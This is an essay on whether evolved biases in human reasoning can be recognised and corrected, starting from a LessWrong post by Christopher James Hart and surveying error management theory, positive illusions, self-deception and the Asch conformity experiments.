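# Evolved flaws in human reasoning and whether people can recognise them

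## The argument that people cannot see the flaws in their own reasoning

People make systematic errors in judgement. For example, they expect building work to finish sooner than it does, and they tend to think they are more fair-minded than their neighbours. Psychologists have identified many such errors, and many researchers attribute at least some of them to evolution. Natural selection shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, and accurate beliefs often help with both, but not always. Some writers also argue that people cannot detect these errors in themselves, because they would have to check their reasoning with the same mind that made the errors.

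Christopher James Hart (2023) stated the argument briefly in *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species*, posted on 31 May 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The post begins with a chess player who gets a perfect move from an AI and cannot follow it. Hart then attributes much human error to a habit of settling what is true by group consensus, and writes that, "as a recursive result of the very same flaw", most people do not grasp how much damage this does. After a commenter complained that the poetic style obscured the thesis, Hart summarised it in a few lines. The first says that human brains are "flawed by design" and that people "generally cannot see this flaw, because of the flaw".

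### The argument in steps

That one line packs several claims together. Spelled out, they run:

1. Natural selection produced systematic errors in human thinking.
2. The people who make these errors cannot see them.
3. Any attempt at correction relies on the same mind that makes the errors.
4. So people cannot reliably find the errors or fix them.

Hart never states the third claim, but "because of the flaw" makes little sense without something like it.

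Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "the same mind" means. If a person checks a judgement with the same process that produced it, the check will probably repeat the error. But a mind has many processes, and someone who badly misjudges how long a job will take can still read a calendar. Other people can also check the judgement, and they have different experience and different stakes even if they share the same ancestors. The conclusion follows only if the error also affects whatever does the checking, and the fact that evolution produced the error does not guarantee that.

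Hart's "because" also implies that the flaw causes its own concealment, which is a stronger claim than saying it is hard to notice. Each human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. Nobody notices it in daily life, yet anyone can find it in a minute with one eye shut and two marks on a sheet of paper. A drunk driver is in a worse position, because alcohol also dulls the judgement needed to decide whether to drive. An experiment in which people overlook a bias in themselves does not show whether the bias is more like the blind spot or the drunkenness, and so whether a simple test would be enough to reveal it or people would need outside help, as the driver needs a friend or a breathalyser.

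People can also recognise an error and still fail to fix it. Much like Hart, the philosopher of biology Pievani argues in *Flat Earthers on a Cruise* that human ancestors had to decide fast about food and threats, and that quick, flawed judgement kept them alive. But he adds that people often make mistakes they know to be mistakes, such as repeatedly putting off a diet. Because people recognise these errors and still make them, the errors count against the claim that people cannot see their flaws but support the claim that they cannot fix them.

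Hart attaches two further claims about AI. The first is that AI is "a totally new model that does not need this flaw". The second is that making AI converge on human thinking puts the flaw back. One commenter asked whether this meant that AI shouldn't do what people want because people want dumb things. Hart answered with an analogy from physics. Newton's mechanics is simpler and relativity is more accurate; each is the better choice in some settings, and anyone who forces them together loses the advantages of both. Human and machine thinking, on this picture, are two models to choose between, and blending them is a mistake. (Hart also denied wanting to hand control "to the first thing that manipulates us properly".)

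The analogy is incomplete. Physicists know where Newton's theory fails because they can test both theories against the same measurements. People would want a comparable test to decide when to prefer a machine's judgement to their own, but they would have to devise and interpret it with the minds that Hart distrusts. The argument about people therefore also applies to the claims about AI. If people can run such a test well, they are less trapped than Hart supposes. Otherwise, they have no good way to tell that the new model works.

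### Bias, scatter and looking inward

A bias is a systematic error in a particular direction. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defined it as the average error across many judgements and contrasted it with "noise", the variability of the errors.

Bathroom scales show the difference. Suppose a person weighs 70 kg. One scale reads 72 every time. Another reads 68, 71, 73, 69 and 69, which averages to exactly 70. The first scale has a bias of 2 kg and no scatter; the second has scatter and, over those five readings, no bias. In general

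reading = true weight + lean + wobble,

and averaging many readings works only on the wobble. If the wobbles are unrelated to one another, the average of 100 readings typically wobbles a tenth as much as a single reading does. The lean is still 2 kg.

The consistency of biases explains much of why they go unnoticed. If a bathroom scale makes random errors, anyone who steps on it twice can see that the readings differ. If it always reads two kilograms too high, the readings agree and so seem accurate. To detect the error, the owner needs something to compare the scale with, such as a bag of cement of known weight or a second scale without the same fault. Once the owner knows the size of the error, they can subtract two kilograms from each reading, even though the scale still shows 72 for someone who weighs 70. Similarly, people who know the size of a bias can correct for it without seeing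 anything differently.

In the same interview, Olivier Sibony gave a human example, in which everyone planning to redecorate a kitchen underestimates how long it will take. If ten people write down their estimates, comparing them reveals how much they differ, but not that they are all too optimistic. Their shared optimism becomes apparent when the work is still unfinished a month after the latest date anyone predicted.

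This sense of "bias" is wider than the everyday one, which usually implies favouritism. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2023), in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, treats typical biases as systematic departures from genuine norms, so he considers a referee who blunders at random incompetent, not biased. A review of Kelly's book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes another referee, who makes the same wrong call in the same situation every time, against both teams alike. His errors are systematic, so he is biased by Kelly's definition, which the reviewer finds counterintuitive. The wide sense is more useful for the question of hidden error because it includes cases like this referee, whose calls all agree with one another, as the heavy scale's readings do.

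The reviewer has another objection that bears more directly on evolution. People who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were following the evidence they had. They were all wrong in the same way, but the fault lay in their evidence. A widespread error therefore does not by itself show a flaw in the mind.

Introspection means looking inward at one's own thoughts to learn what one thinks and why. Metacognition is broader and includes any way of judging or monitoring one's own thinking, such as feeling unsure of an answer and rechecking a sum. A student can judge their own thinking by introspection or by looking at past marks. The difference comes up in research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than other people. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, describe it as a presumed metacognitive error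 and test several explanations. One is that people rely on introspection to assess themselves, find nothing that feels like bias, and conclude that there is none. A rival explanation is that the people who rate themselves as less biased really are less biased.

### "By design", with no designer

Evolution has no plans, so "design" in the phrase "flawed by design" is biologists' shorthand for traits that spread because they helped their bearers leave descendants. An error could be part of the design in that sense if the error itself helped in this way. It could also be a side effect of a trait that helped, or a defect that did too little harm for selection to remove it. McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that are adaptive in themselves and not just by-products of a biased system. They concluded that, among the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions qualified (roughly, overly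 rosy beliefs about oneself and one's prospects). If they are right, few errors are "designed" in the strict sense.

The looser term "evolved flaw" covers all these routes. It means a bias that natural selection produced, or failed to remove, in the normal working of the human mind. This definition excludes the effects of brain injury and errors that people pick up from a bad textbook.

A bias in reasoning is not necessarily a flaw. The *Handbook of Evolutionary Psychology*, quoted in RealKM's *Cognitive bias sorting and resources* (2020), defines cognitive bias as human cognition reliably producing representations "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality". This definition measures bias against truth, but selection can favour a distortion that helps people survive. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in social judgment*, therefore warn that showing a bias does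 not logically show a flaw. *Adaptive rationality*, by Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, sorts the evidence for biases into rules of thumb, tendencies to make the less harmful error, and artifacts of the experiments. Artifacts are not evolved flaws, so the number of reported biases is a poor guide to how many flaws evolution left in human reasoning.

### How much the conclusion claims

"People cannot reliably find or fix their evolved flaws" can mean very different things:

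- Some flaws are invisible to introspection. Looking inward will not reveal them.
- Some flaws are invisible to any individual, whatever that person tries alone.
- Some flaws are invisible to every human method, including instruments, statistics, written records and the criticism of other people.

Evidence that people cannot detect their own biases by introspection is fairly easy to collect. A researcher measures how biased people's answers are, asks them whether they were biased, and compares the two. Kelly thinks the result is inevitable because introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to detect bias, and "even God could not have made us" otherwise. The scale suggests why someone might think so. Whether its reading is biased depends on the true weight, and looking harder at the dial does not reveal the true weight. If Kelly is right, this part of Hart's argument does not depend on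 evolution. It would then be hard to see why a machine inspecting its own workings should be exempt.

Showing that no individual can see a flaw takes more evidence. A builder who records every estimate for ten years and compares it with the finishing date is doing far more than introspecting, and does it without anyone's help. Experiments in which people only reflect on their answers do not test this case. Researchers would have to give people records, time and a reason to care, and find that they still missed the bias. Hart's opponents on this point include the LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* (2007) called the human brain a flawed lens that can understand its own flaws and correct for them.

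A flaw that no human method could detect is a different matter. The closest developed debate is about ignorance rather than bias. The new mysterians, among them Noam Chomsky and Colin McGinn, hold that an evolved brain must be permanently unable to grasp some truths, much as a dog's brain cannot grasp prime numbers. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that the mysterians consider only a single unaided brain. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they can study it with the right film and detectors. No climate scientist can model the atmosphere in their head, or needs to. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis also imagine alien anthropologists visiting 40,000 years ago and reporting that humans, having evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. That report would have been wrong, even though the brain has changed little since then.

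Boudry and colleagues argue that to establish the pessimistic claim, a mysterian must show that no possible combination of tools and collaborators, including ones not yet invented, would bring people any closer to an answer. They add that to declare consciousness a permanent mystery, McGinn must already know a fair amount about consciousness, about the human mind and about why the two don't fit. The pessimistic claim is even harder to establish for bias, because anyone who could name a bias and say which way it skews judgment would have found it by a human method. So nobody can give an example of a bias that people cannot detect, and the case has to rest on general considerations.

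Extending what the mind can reach does not necessarily correct its biases. A telescope shows more sky, but people still choose where to point it and which observations to discard. A bias that everyone shares could therefore persist even with a great many instruments. Boudry and colleagues accept that inquiry might one day stop, but they expect progress to become slower and harder, with no definite end point. The same might be true of correcting bias, in which case "cannot reliably fix" would mean that people can fix their biases, but with increasing effort.

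They also distinguish having an accurate account of something from grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can work out how many faces and edges a four-dimensional cube has, though perhaps none of them can picture one. Similarly, a person might prove that their estimates are too short without ever feeling that they are. I suspect most readers will find that much of what makes Hart's argument persuasive is this missing feeling.

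Evidence that people cannot see flaws in their own reasoning through introspection is often treated as evidence that they cannot see them by any method. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, similarly complains that the mysterians' vagueness about how biology constrains science often leads to the "unwarranted conclusion" that parts of the world are closed to us. Hart's wording could lead readers to the same mistake. Hart says people "generally" cannot see the flaw, which leaves room for exceptions, and plainly claims to be one. But the call for a totally new model makes most sense if no human method could reveal the flaw.

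Experiments are a human method, and researchers have used them to find biases that the subjects missed, so the experiments cannot show that people are unable to recognise flaws in human reasoning. The biases listed in psychology textbooks offer optimists only limited reassurance, however, because a bias is listed only if someone has detected it. Human methods would therefore have a perfect record on the listed biases regardless of how many others remained undetected.

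## How natural selection can favour systematic error

The first step of Hart's argument is that natural selection produced systematic errors in human thinking. Biologists and psychologists have proposed several ways in which errors could survive selection, even though an animal that misjudges how far it can jump will tend to leave fewer descendants than one that judges well. The best developed of these proposals is error management theory, which Haselton and Buss put forward in 2000.

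A yes-or-no judgement can go wrong in two ways. A smoke alarm, for example, can go off for burnt toast or stay silent during a fire. Silence during a fire is far more harmful, so manufacturers make alarms sensitive and customers put up with false alarms. According to error management theory, natural selection has shaped many human judgements in the same way, favouring the less harmful mistake even where this increases the total number of mistakes.

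### A snake in the grass

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) illustrates the theory with an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. Suppose there are nine sticks for every snake. Fleeing from a stick wastes a little energy, which counts as 1 unit of harm. Staying beside a snake counts as 10 units, and correct decisions count as zero.

Over 100 encounters, an animal that always flees makes 90 mistakes and loses 90 units, while one that never flees makes only 10 mistakes but loses 100. The animal that always flees does slightly better despite being wrong nine times as often. If failing to flee a real threat means losing 50 units instead of 10, the gap is much wider, at 90 against 500.

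A better animal would look before deciding. How much a glimpse should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that shape if the object is a snake, divided by the probability of seeing it if the object is a stick. A ratio of 3 means that snakes produce the shape three times as often as sticks do, and a ratio of 1 means that the glimpse is no help. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the animal multiplies its earlier odds by this ratio:

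odds of a snake after looking = (1/9) × likelihood ratio.

Fleeing is the cheaper choice when the chance of a snake times the cost of a miss exceeds the chance of a stick times the cost of a false alarm. In other words, the odds of a snake must exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Combining this with Bayes' rule, the animal should flee once the likelihood ratio exceeds

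(odds against a snake) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a miss is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 9 × 1/10 = 0.9. A useless glimpse has a ratio of 1, just above that threshold, which is why always fleeing narrowly beat never fleeing. If a miss is 50 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.18, and the animal should flee even from a shape that sticks produce five times as often as snakes do. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 9, and the animal should flee only when it has strong evidence of a snake.

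By the same reasoning, selection can favour excessive doubt. Haselton and Nettle consider a woman judging whether a man will stay and help to raise a child. If she wrongly trusts him, she may have to raise the child alone, but if she wrongly doubts him, she loses one suitor. The theory therefore predicts that women will underestimate men's commitment, and Haselton and Buss reported that they do.

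### Sounds that seem too close

Some of the better evidence comes from hearing. According to Haselton and Nettle, the psychologist John Neuhoff and his colleagues moved loudspeakers along cables and asked people to judge the sounds. A sound that grows louder is usually coming closer. Listeners judged such sounds to be moving faster than matched sounds that grew quieter, and to be nearer when the distance was the same. Neuhoff's explanation is that getting ready too early for an approaching object does little harm compared with getting ready too late and being hit by it.

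The listeners had to judge where a sound was, not jump out of the way, so the finding is better evidence of distorted perception than many cases of people fleeing from sticks would be. Even a critic of the wider theory, Fox (2024), grants in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt* that people may well inherit biases in perception and in reactions such as disgust, but argues that they learn their biases in belief. In Fox's view, people inherit an ability to adjust how much evidence they demand, based on what they have learned about the consequences of being wrong.

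Fox's best example is women's doubt about men's commitment. Women past the menopause do not show this bias, and neither do women strongly interested in a committed relationship. Fox argues that an unsupported pregnancy is less of a concern for both groups, so their judgements fit the consequences they themselves face. This pattern does not rule out inheritance, because an inherited bias could also depend on circumstances. But it shows that a bias can match the theory's predictions without being inherited in a fixed form.

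### Cautious behaviour with accurate beliefs

In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) raised the more basic objection that an animal can keep running from sticks without having false beliefs about them.

Suppose the animal knows exactly how probable a snake is, and call that probability p. Let z be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Staying costs p × z on average and fleeing costs 1 − p, so the animal should flee whenever

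p > 1/(1 + z).

When z is 10, the animal should flee at any probability above 1 in 11, or about 9%. When z is 50, it should flee above 1 in 51, or about 2%. These are the same thresholds as before, written as probabilities instead of likelihood ratios. An animal that runs at a 10% chance of a snake may be perfectly aware that it is probably running from a stick. (McKay and Efferson's full model also allows for some randomness in choices. The formula here applies when the animal always takes the better option.)

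Even a modest difference in harm between the two mistakes can produce considerable caution, because the threshold falls fastest at first. It is 1/2 when the mistakes are equally harmful, 1/5 when a miss is four times as harmful, and 1/21 when a miss is twenty times as harmful.

McKay and Efferson give the example of George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he knows that 2% of women would welcome his approach, and a missed opportunity matters so much more than a slap that he will act on a 1% chance. He will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time. An onlooker might think he overestimates his appeal, even though he knows his chances exactly.

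They trace the confusion to a definition. Haselton and Nettle count someone as adopting a belief if they are "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that standard, a driver who fastens a seat belt believes that a crash is coming. If error management theory is only the claim that creatures should avoid serious mistakes, it is correct but adds little to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice, in which outcomes are weighted by their probabilities. When cautious behaviour comes from a distorted belief, observers cannot tell from the behaviour alone which belief is distorted. An animal that is too wary of snakes might overestimate how many there are or how much harm a bite does.

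In a convincing test, accurate and distorted beliefs must lead to different choices. Wilke and Barrett had people predict hits and misses in a computer foraging game, and the players expected streaks although the sequence was random. They earned the same for every correct guess, so unequal payoffs could not explain the pattern. But McKay and Efferson point out that on a random sequence every way of guessing earns the same on average, so a player who knew it was random lost nothing by betting on streaks. They suggest using a sequence that alternates more often than chance would produce, so that anyone who still bets on streaks loses money.

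They find better evidence in a 1982 study by Antonia Abbey, in which hidden observers watched pairs of strangers talking. Male observers saw more sexual interest in the women than female observers did. Both groups had watched the same conversations, so it is hard to see how both could be judging without bias, unless men and women came to the experiment with different past experience.

### What the theory still has to assume

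Even if a distortion is proven, it is unclear why selection would distort a listener's estimate of when an approaching object will arrive instead of adjusting the listener's response. A listener with an accurate estimate could get the same protection by moving early, and could also use the estimate for other purposes, such as hitting the object with a stick.

McKay and Efferson answer that error management theory needs the extra assumption that something limits a creature's ability to form accurate beliefs. ("Accurate" here means as well supported as the available evidence allows, not necessarily true.) If a creature's estimates will be wrong anyway, it is better for them to err in the safer direction.

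Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, suggest what the limits might be. Tracking how likely and how harmful every outcome would be is hard for any brain. A biased estimate might take less time or effort to produce, or might need only a small change to existing machinery. Selection also cannot reach a better design if every intermediate step leaves the animal worse off. These are plausible reasons to expect a limit, but the theory's defenders would still have to show that one applied to a particular bias. McKay and Efferson also point out that this kind of argument fits awkwardly with evolutionary psychology. A brain that used one general system for everything would have to compromise between tasks, but many evolutionary psychologists believe the mind consists of specialised parts, which selection could presumably tune separately.

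Memory is another possible limit. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a decision maker whose sources of information do not fit into a single joint probability distribution. In the model, a certain amount of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, minimises the memory required and makes errors much less likely. If human minds work like this, some confirmation bias would exist because it improves accuracy under these conditions, not because it gives up accuracy to avoid a serious mistake.

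Models of this sort show what selection could favour, and in them too the same behaviour can come from different beliefs. Johnson and colleagues describe one in which overconfidence evolves when rivals are uncertain of each other's strength and the prize is large enough compared with the losses from fighting. The overconfident contestants behave just like fully informed ones who add a premium for risk. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) finds that, in a game where two players divide a growing resource, selection can favour players who are too optimistic about what their opponent will do next. But a taste for risk might fit the same results, according to the paper.

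In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) tried to distinguish inherited distortions of belief from careful choices experimentally. They had 670 people in Zurich guess whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red came up a third of the time, and each person saw a private clue that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, missing a red cost twice as much as missing a blue, which led people to make the less costly mistake more often. The researchers also tried to trigger a suspected evolved bias towards detecting hidden agents by describing the gains and losses under red as rewards and punishments. The wording had no detectable effect. That may only mean that a few words on a screen are too weak a trigger, but the experiment supports careful choice much more clearly than inherited distortion.

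### False beliefs that help because people believe them

In error management theory, false alarms are an accepted consequence of avoiding something worse. McKay and Dennett's *The Evolution of Misbelief* sets a stricter test, requiring the false belief to benefit its holder directly.

Some false beliefs come from a breakdown in the mind, as when a patient with dementia takes his own reflection for a stranger who is following him. Others arise while the mind is working normally. Most of these are side effects of limits that selection has tolerated. For example, people believe skilful liars and see a straight stick as bent where it enters water.

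To pass McKay and Dennett's test, a candidate had to be a real belief, which ruled out cautious habits and gut reactions. A visitor who trembles on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon does not believe she is about to fall. The belief also had to be useful in itself, and the false beliefs produced by error management are not. An oversensitive smoke alarm is better for a household than an undersensitive one, but its false alarms do no good, and an alarm that detected every fire without them would be better still. Religious belief did not pass either. In some experiments people behaved more generously after reading words such as "God", but it was unclear whether belief was the cause, since words such as "civic" had a similar effect.

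McKay and Dennett were left with positive illusions. In one study they cite, 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and warmth, which might help keep couples together while they raise children. Their most striking evidence is that, among men diagnosed with AIDS in the 1980s, those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis and number of symptoms. False hope itself seems to have helped the men live longer, perhaps by reducing the body's response to stress. But the men weren't randomly assigned their attitudes, so some may have been realistic because they could tell they were getting worse in ways that the measurements missed.

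Several commentators rejected even positive illusions as a candidate. In *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010), Ruth Millikan questioned whether they meet the criteria. In *"Can do" attitudes* (2010), Flanagan argued that some of them are hopes or attitudes, not beliefs. A tennis player who thinks "I can win" may also be right. McKay and Dennett replied in *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief* that competitors often believe they *will* win, and when both do, one of them is wrong.

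Cokely and Feltz, in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief*, argued that most drivers really are better than average, because a small number cause most accidents. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one each and nine out of ten beat it. McKay and Dennett accepted the point about driving but replied that people also overrate themselves on traits without this lopsided distribution. Their answer to the psychologist David Dunning was less convincing. He said that evolved illusions should be strongest in tasks that matter for survival and reproduction, but nobody had checked whether they were. The commentators also disagreed about whether positive illusions are common outside Western societies.

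Researchers can reject the case for positive illusions and still think that useful false beliefs are common. Wilson and Lynn (2010) found that case weak but thought that people rely heavily on other adaptive misbeliefs, and Cokely and Feltz also expected there to be many more. The disagreement is therefore partly about which false beliefs are adaptive.

### Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

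The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed another way selection could favour error in his foreword to the first edition of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals gain by deceiving one another, selection will also favour those that can spot deception. Liars may give themselves away through signs of nervousness, so selection might then favour liars who do not know that they are lying. In 2011 Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel expanded on the idea, adding that a person who believes a falsehood does not have to keep both the truth and the lie in mind, and that other people punish an honest mistake less severely than a lie.

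In 2009, McKay and Dennett found no direct evidence for the theory and reported preliminary results against it. Strangers talked briefly in groups and then played a game in which each could cooperate with or cheat the others. When players chose one partner to double the stakes with, they were less likely to pick people who scored high on a self-deception questionnaire. McKay and Dennett also described a theoretical problem. Someone who lies about where the food is and believes the lie will go hungry too. Trivers supposed that the truth remains in the mind but outside consciousness, in which case it would have to guide the search for food unconsciously.

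Better evidence came in 2019, when the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele published two experiments with 688 people in all. Participants took a demanding test, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. This half became more overconfident in their private estimates of their own performance, before they had met anyone to convince. The researchers also raised some participants' confidence by giving them partly random feedback, and those participants were more persuasive face to face. The experiments leave open whether this tendency evolved because it helps people deceive others or whether people learn that confidence impresses others.

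### Reasoning as a tool for persuasion

In 2011 the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved to help people persuade others and avoid being persuaded by bad arguments. By reasoning they meant producing and evaluating reasons, which is a small part of what a mind does. On their theory, a speaker should look for points on their own side and leave the other side to find the objections, while a listener should be more demanding. The one-sidedness that looks like a defect in someone thinking alone would then be a normal feature of reasoning.

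Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems, wrote down their arguments, and later judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected their own argument, and they rejected it more often when it was bad. Discussion can help too. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, compared with about three quarters of small groups.

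The puzzle result is weaker evidence for the evolutionary claim than it looks. A correct answer to the card puzzle is easy to recognise once explained, so groups would do better on almost any theory of what reasoning is for. The result with the swapped arguments is harder to explain without the theory, but it shows how people reason now, and they may have acquired the habit from a lifetime of arguing. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* notes that other animals also show the bias, and they do not exchange reasons or have anyone to persuade. Mercier and Sperber could reply that the animals' bias differs from people's search for arguments, but then their theory explains less of what psychologists call confirmation bias.

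### Leftovers and mismatches

In the remaining route, the error need never have been useful, because selection can only modify what already exists. The human retina, for example, has its wiring in front of the cells that detect light, an arrangement no camera designer would choose. In his 2008 book *Kluge*, the psychologist Gary Marcus compared the mind to a kluge, an engineering term for a clumsy solution that works well enough.

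Marcus's main example is memory. A computer can find a stored item by its address, but a person depends on cues. Similar memories therefore interfere with one another, and whatever comes to mind most easily has too much influence. This could explain many errors of judgement. When Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked married couples in 1979 to estimate their own shares of household tasks, the two estimates usually added up to more than 100%. One explanation is that both partners remember their own work more easily, which could produce the error even if neither gained anything from it.

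It is hard to tell when a design is really clumsy, because even forgetting, which looks like a defect, can be useful. John Anderson and Lael Schooler found in 1991 that the chance of a word appearing in a *New York Times* headline falls with the time since it last appeared, following much the same curve as human forgetting. A memory that forgets at that rate keeps what is most likely to be needed. Anyone who calls a feature a kluge has to show that a better design was possible with the same resources, and hardly anyone can do that for a brain.

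A mismatch differs from a leftover because the design may have been excellent in the conditions that shaped it. McKay and Dennett mention the immune system, which attacks a transplanted heart that would save the patient's life. It evolved to attack foreign tissue in ancestors who never received transplants. Johnson and colleagues expect error management biases to misfire in the same way, since the harms that shaped them may no longer apply. But nobody recorded how harmful each mistake was to our ancestors. Johnson and colleagues also argue that two mistakes will almost never be equally harmful, so nearly every psychological bias could fit the theory. Each bias that fits therefore gives the theory little support, unless the theory predicted the bias's direction in advance.

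### Which of these errors would be hidden from their owners

These routes make the first step of Hart's argument plausible, though the evidence for a particular bias is often limited. They differ considerably in how well they support the second step, that people cannot see their errors.

If error management works through cautious action, the animal need not hold a false belief. It can avoid the thing in the grass while knowing that it is probably a stick. If error management works by distorting perception, a listener hears a sound as closer than it is and cannot detect the error by introspection. The listener could still discover the error with a tape measure, and nothing in the theory would prevent them from believing the measurement. In that respect the error resembles the blind spot in the eye. In the model by Efferson and colleagues, biased agents are unaware of their bias, but the researchers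 assumed this when they built the model.

Even these unaware agents can sometimes get much closer to the truth without discovering their bias. Suppose there is only a stick, and the agents think their eyes are right 90% of the time. Under the strongest bias the model then allows, new evidence tends to raise their belief in a snake while that belief is below 1 in 8 and lower it above that level, so they never quite reach the truth. If they think their eyes are right only 60% of the time, a strong bias can keep pushing their beliefs the wrong way.

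McKay and Dennett give a reason to think that many constant errors will not last. People who put on distorting lenses blunder about at first but adjust within days. A steady error in a signal lasts only if the rest of the brain cannot learn to allow for it. They imagine an alarm clock that secretly sets itself ten minutes fast overnight to give its owner extra time to get ready. The trick stops working as soon as the owner finds out. Positive illusions are similar, because a patient cannot draw comfort from a recovery that he knows will not happen. They should therefore persist mainly where experience does not flatly contradict them. Even so, someone can accept that most people are too optimistic and remain optimistic about their own case.

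The kluge account makes no general prediction about whether people will notice their own errors. People notice at once when they cannot remember a name, but a couple might never compare their estimates of how much housework each of them does. Mercier and Sperber predict that people will overlook weaknesses in their own arguments but that their opponents will find them fairly easily.

Selection favours the concealment itself only in the theory of Trivers and von Hippel. If they are right, a person who looked inward and found the truth would lose the advantage. This comes close to Hart's claim that people cannot see the flaw "because of the flaw". But the theory covers only matters on which people gain by misleading others, such as their abilities and motives, so it gives no reason to expect people to deceive themselves about the distance of a sound.

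## Trusting the group as the supposed central flaw

In *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species*, Hart blames a flaw that none of these theories describes, a "group status" bias. Hart argues that human ancestors evolved a habit of going along with the group because they had to act together when they hunted or fought, and that people now use the same habit to decide what is true. Hart accepts that people need some consensus, for example about what words mean, but sees a problem when a group agrees on ideas that contradict one another. Members who check their beliefs only against those of other members will not find the contradiction, and they will build more false beliefs on it.

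Hart gives no evidence that a habit of acting together spread to judging facts, and it might not have. Hunters can gain by agreeing on a mediocre plan, because a party that splits up may catch nothing. But agreeing that a river is safe to drink from does not make it safe, and people who went along with the group could die from drinking the water.

### Lines on a card

The best-known evidence that people follow a group against plain facts comes from an experiment the psychologist Solomon Asch described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials his helpers all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end and heard most of their answers before he spoke. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters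 of an inch, and people judging alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 subjects followed the majority in 36.8% of their answers on those 12 trials. About a quarter never went along, while a few nearly always did.

Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right. Some had not wanted to spoil the results, and others thought that the disagreement showed a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Many suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker or were misled by an optical illusion, but gave the majority's answer anyway. Hart's description fits the people who decided that they must be wrong, but not those who suspected an illusion and changed only what they said.

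Yielding was not clearly a mistake in reasoning, either. If seven people with normal eyesight judge a line separately and all disagree with an eighth, the eighth is probably wrong. But Asch's subjects do not seem to have treated the others as separate witnesses. They followed a single opponent 3.6% of the time, two opponents 13.6% and three opponents 31.8%, and adding more, up to fifteen, made little further difference. Unanimity had a much larger effect. Errors fell to a quarter of their previous level when one other person gave the right answer, and to 9% when the dissenter chose a line even more wrong than the majority's.

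According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, a British replication in 1980 found almost no conformity, which raised the possibility that the effect was specific to 1950s America. Most later results suggest otherwise. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 students in Bern, each sitting among five confederates. Students followed the wrong majority 33% of the time, or 25% when they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer. The average across 44 earlier replications was also 25%.

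The Bern students then answered political questions aloud. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average gap over five such questions was 38 percentage points. This result is closer to what worries Hart, because nobody can settle a political question by looking at a card. However, the students may not have thought much about these questions before, and they may not have believed what they said in front of strangers.

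### When copying the majority works

Evolutionary models suggest instead that people came to copy the majority because it is often right. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson published an early model in 1985. Their term "conformist transmission" means copying the most common behaviour more often than its share of the population would predict. If 60% of a village plants early and each newcomer copies one villager at random, about 60% of newcomers will plant early. If the newcomers are conformists, more than 60% will.

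Suppose that a newcomer watches three villagers and does what most of them do. If a proportion q of the village behaves in the best way, the newcomer will do so with probability

3q² − 2q³.

When q is 0.6, this is about 0.65, so a newcomer who would be right 62% of the time by experimenting alone does better by copying the majority. When q is 0.4, it is only 0.35. Copying the majority magnifies any advantage or disadvantage the village already has.

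In Boyd and Richerson's model, the best behaviour is usually common, because local people have had time to learn it and only migrants bring in worse ones. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected that conditions also change over time. Just after a change, most people are still doing what used to work, so conformists copy the wrong thing. Henrich and Boyd tested this objection with computer simulations in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (1998). The simulated individuals inherited how much they relied on copying and how strongly they conformed when they copied, and nearly all of them started out learning alone.

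Strong conformity evolved under most conditions, provided there was at least a little migration. It collapsed only when the environment changed in more than about 40% of generations. The overall amount of copying was much more sensitive to change. Individuals learned from others about two thirds of the time when the environment had a 2% chance of changing in each generation, but only a fifth of the time when the chance was 30%. They also copied less when they could easily find the answer themselves. Henrich and Boyd illustrate this with two examples: people soon learn not to touch a hot radiator cap, but hardly anyone could discover from their own experience that sunbathing causes skin cancer decades later.

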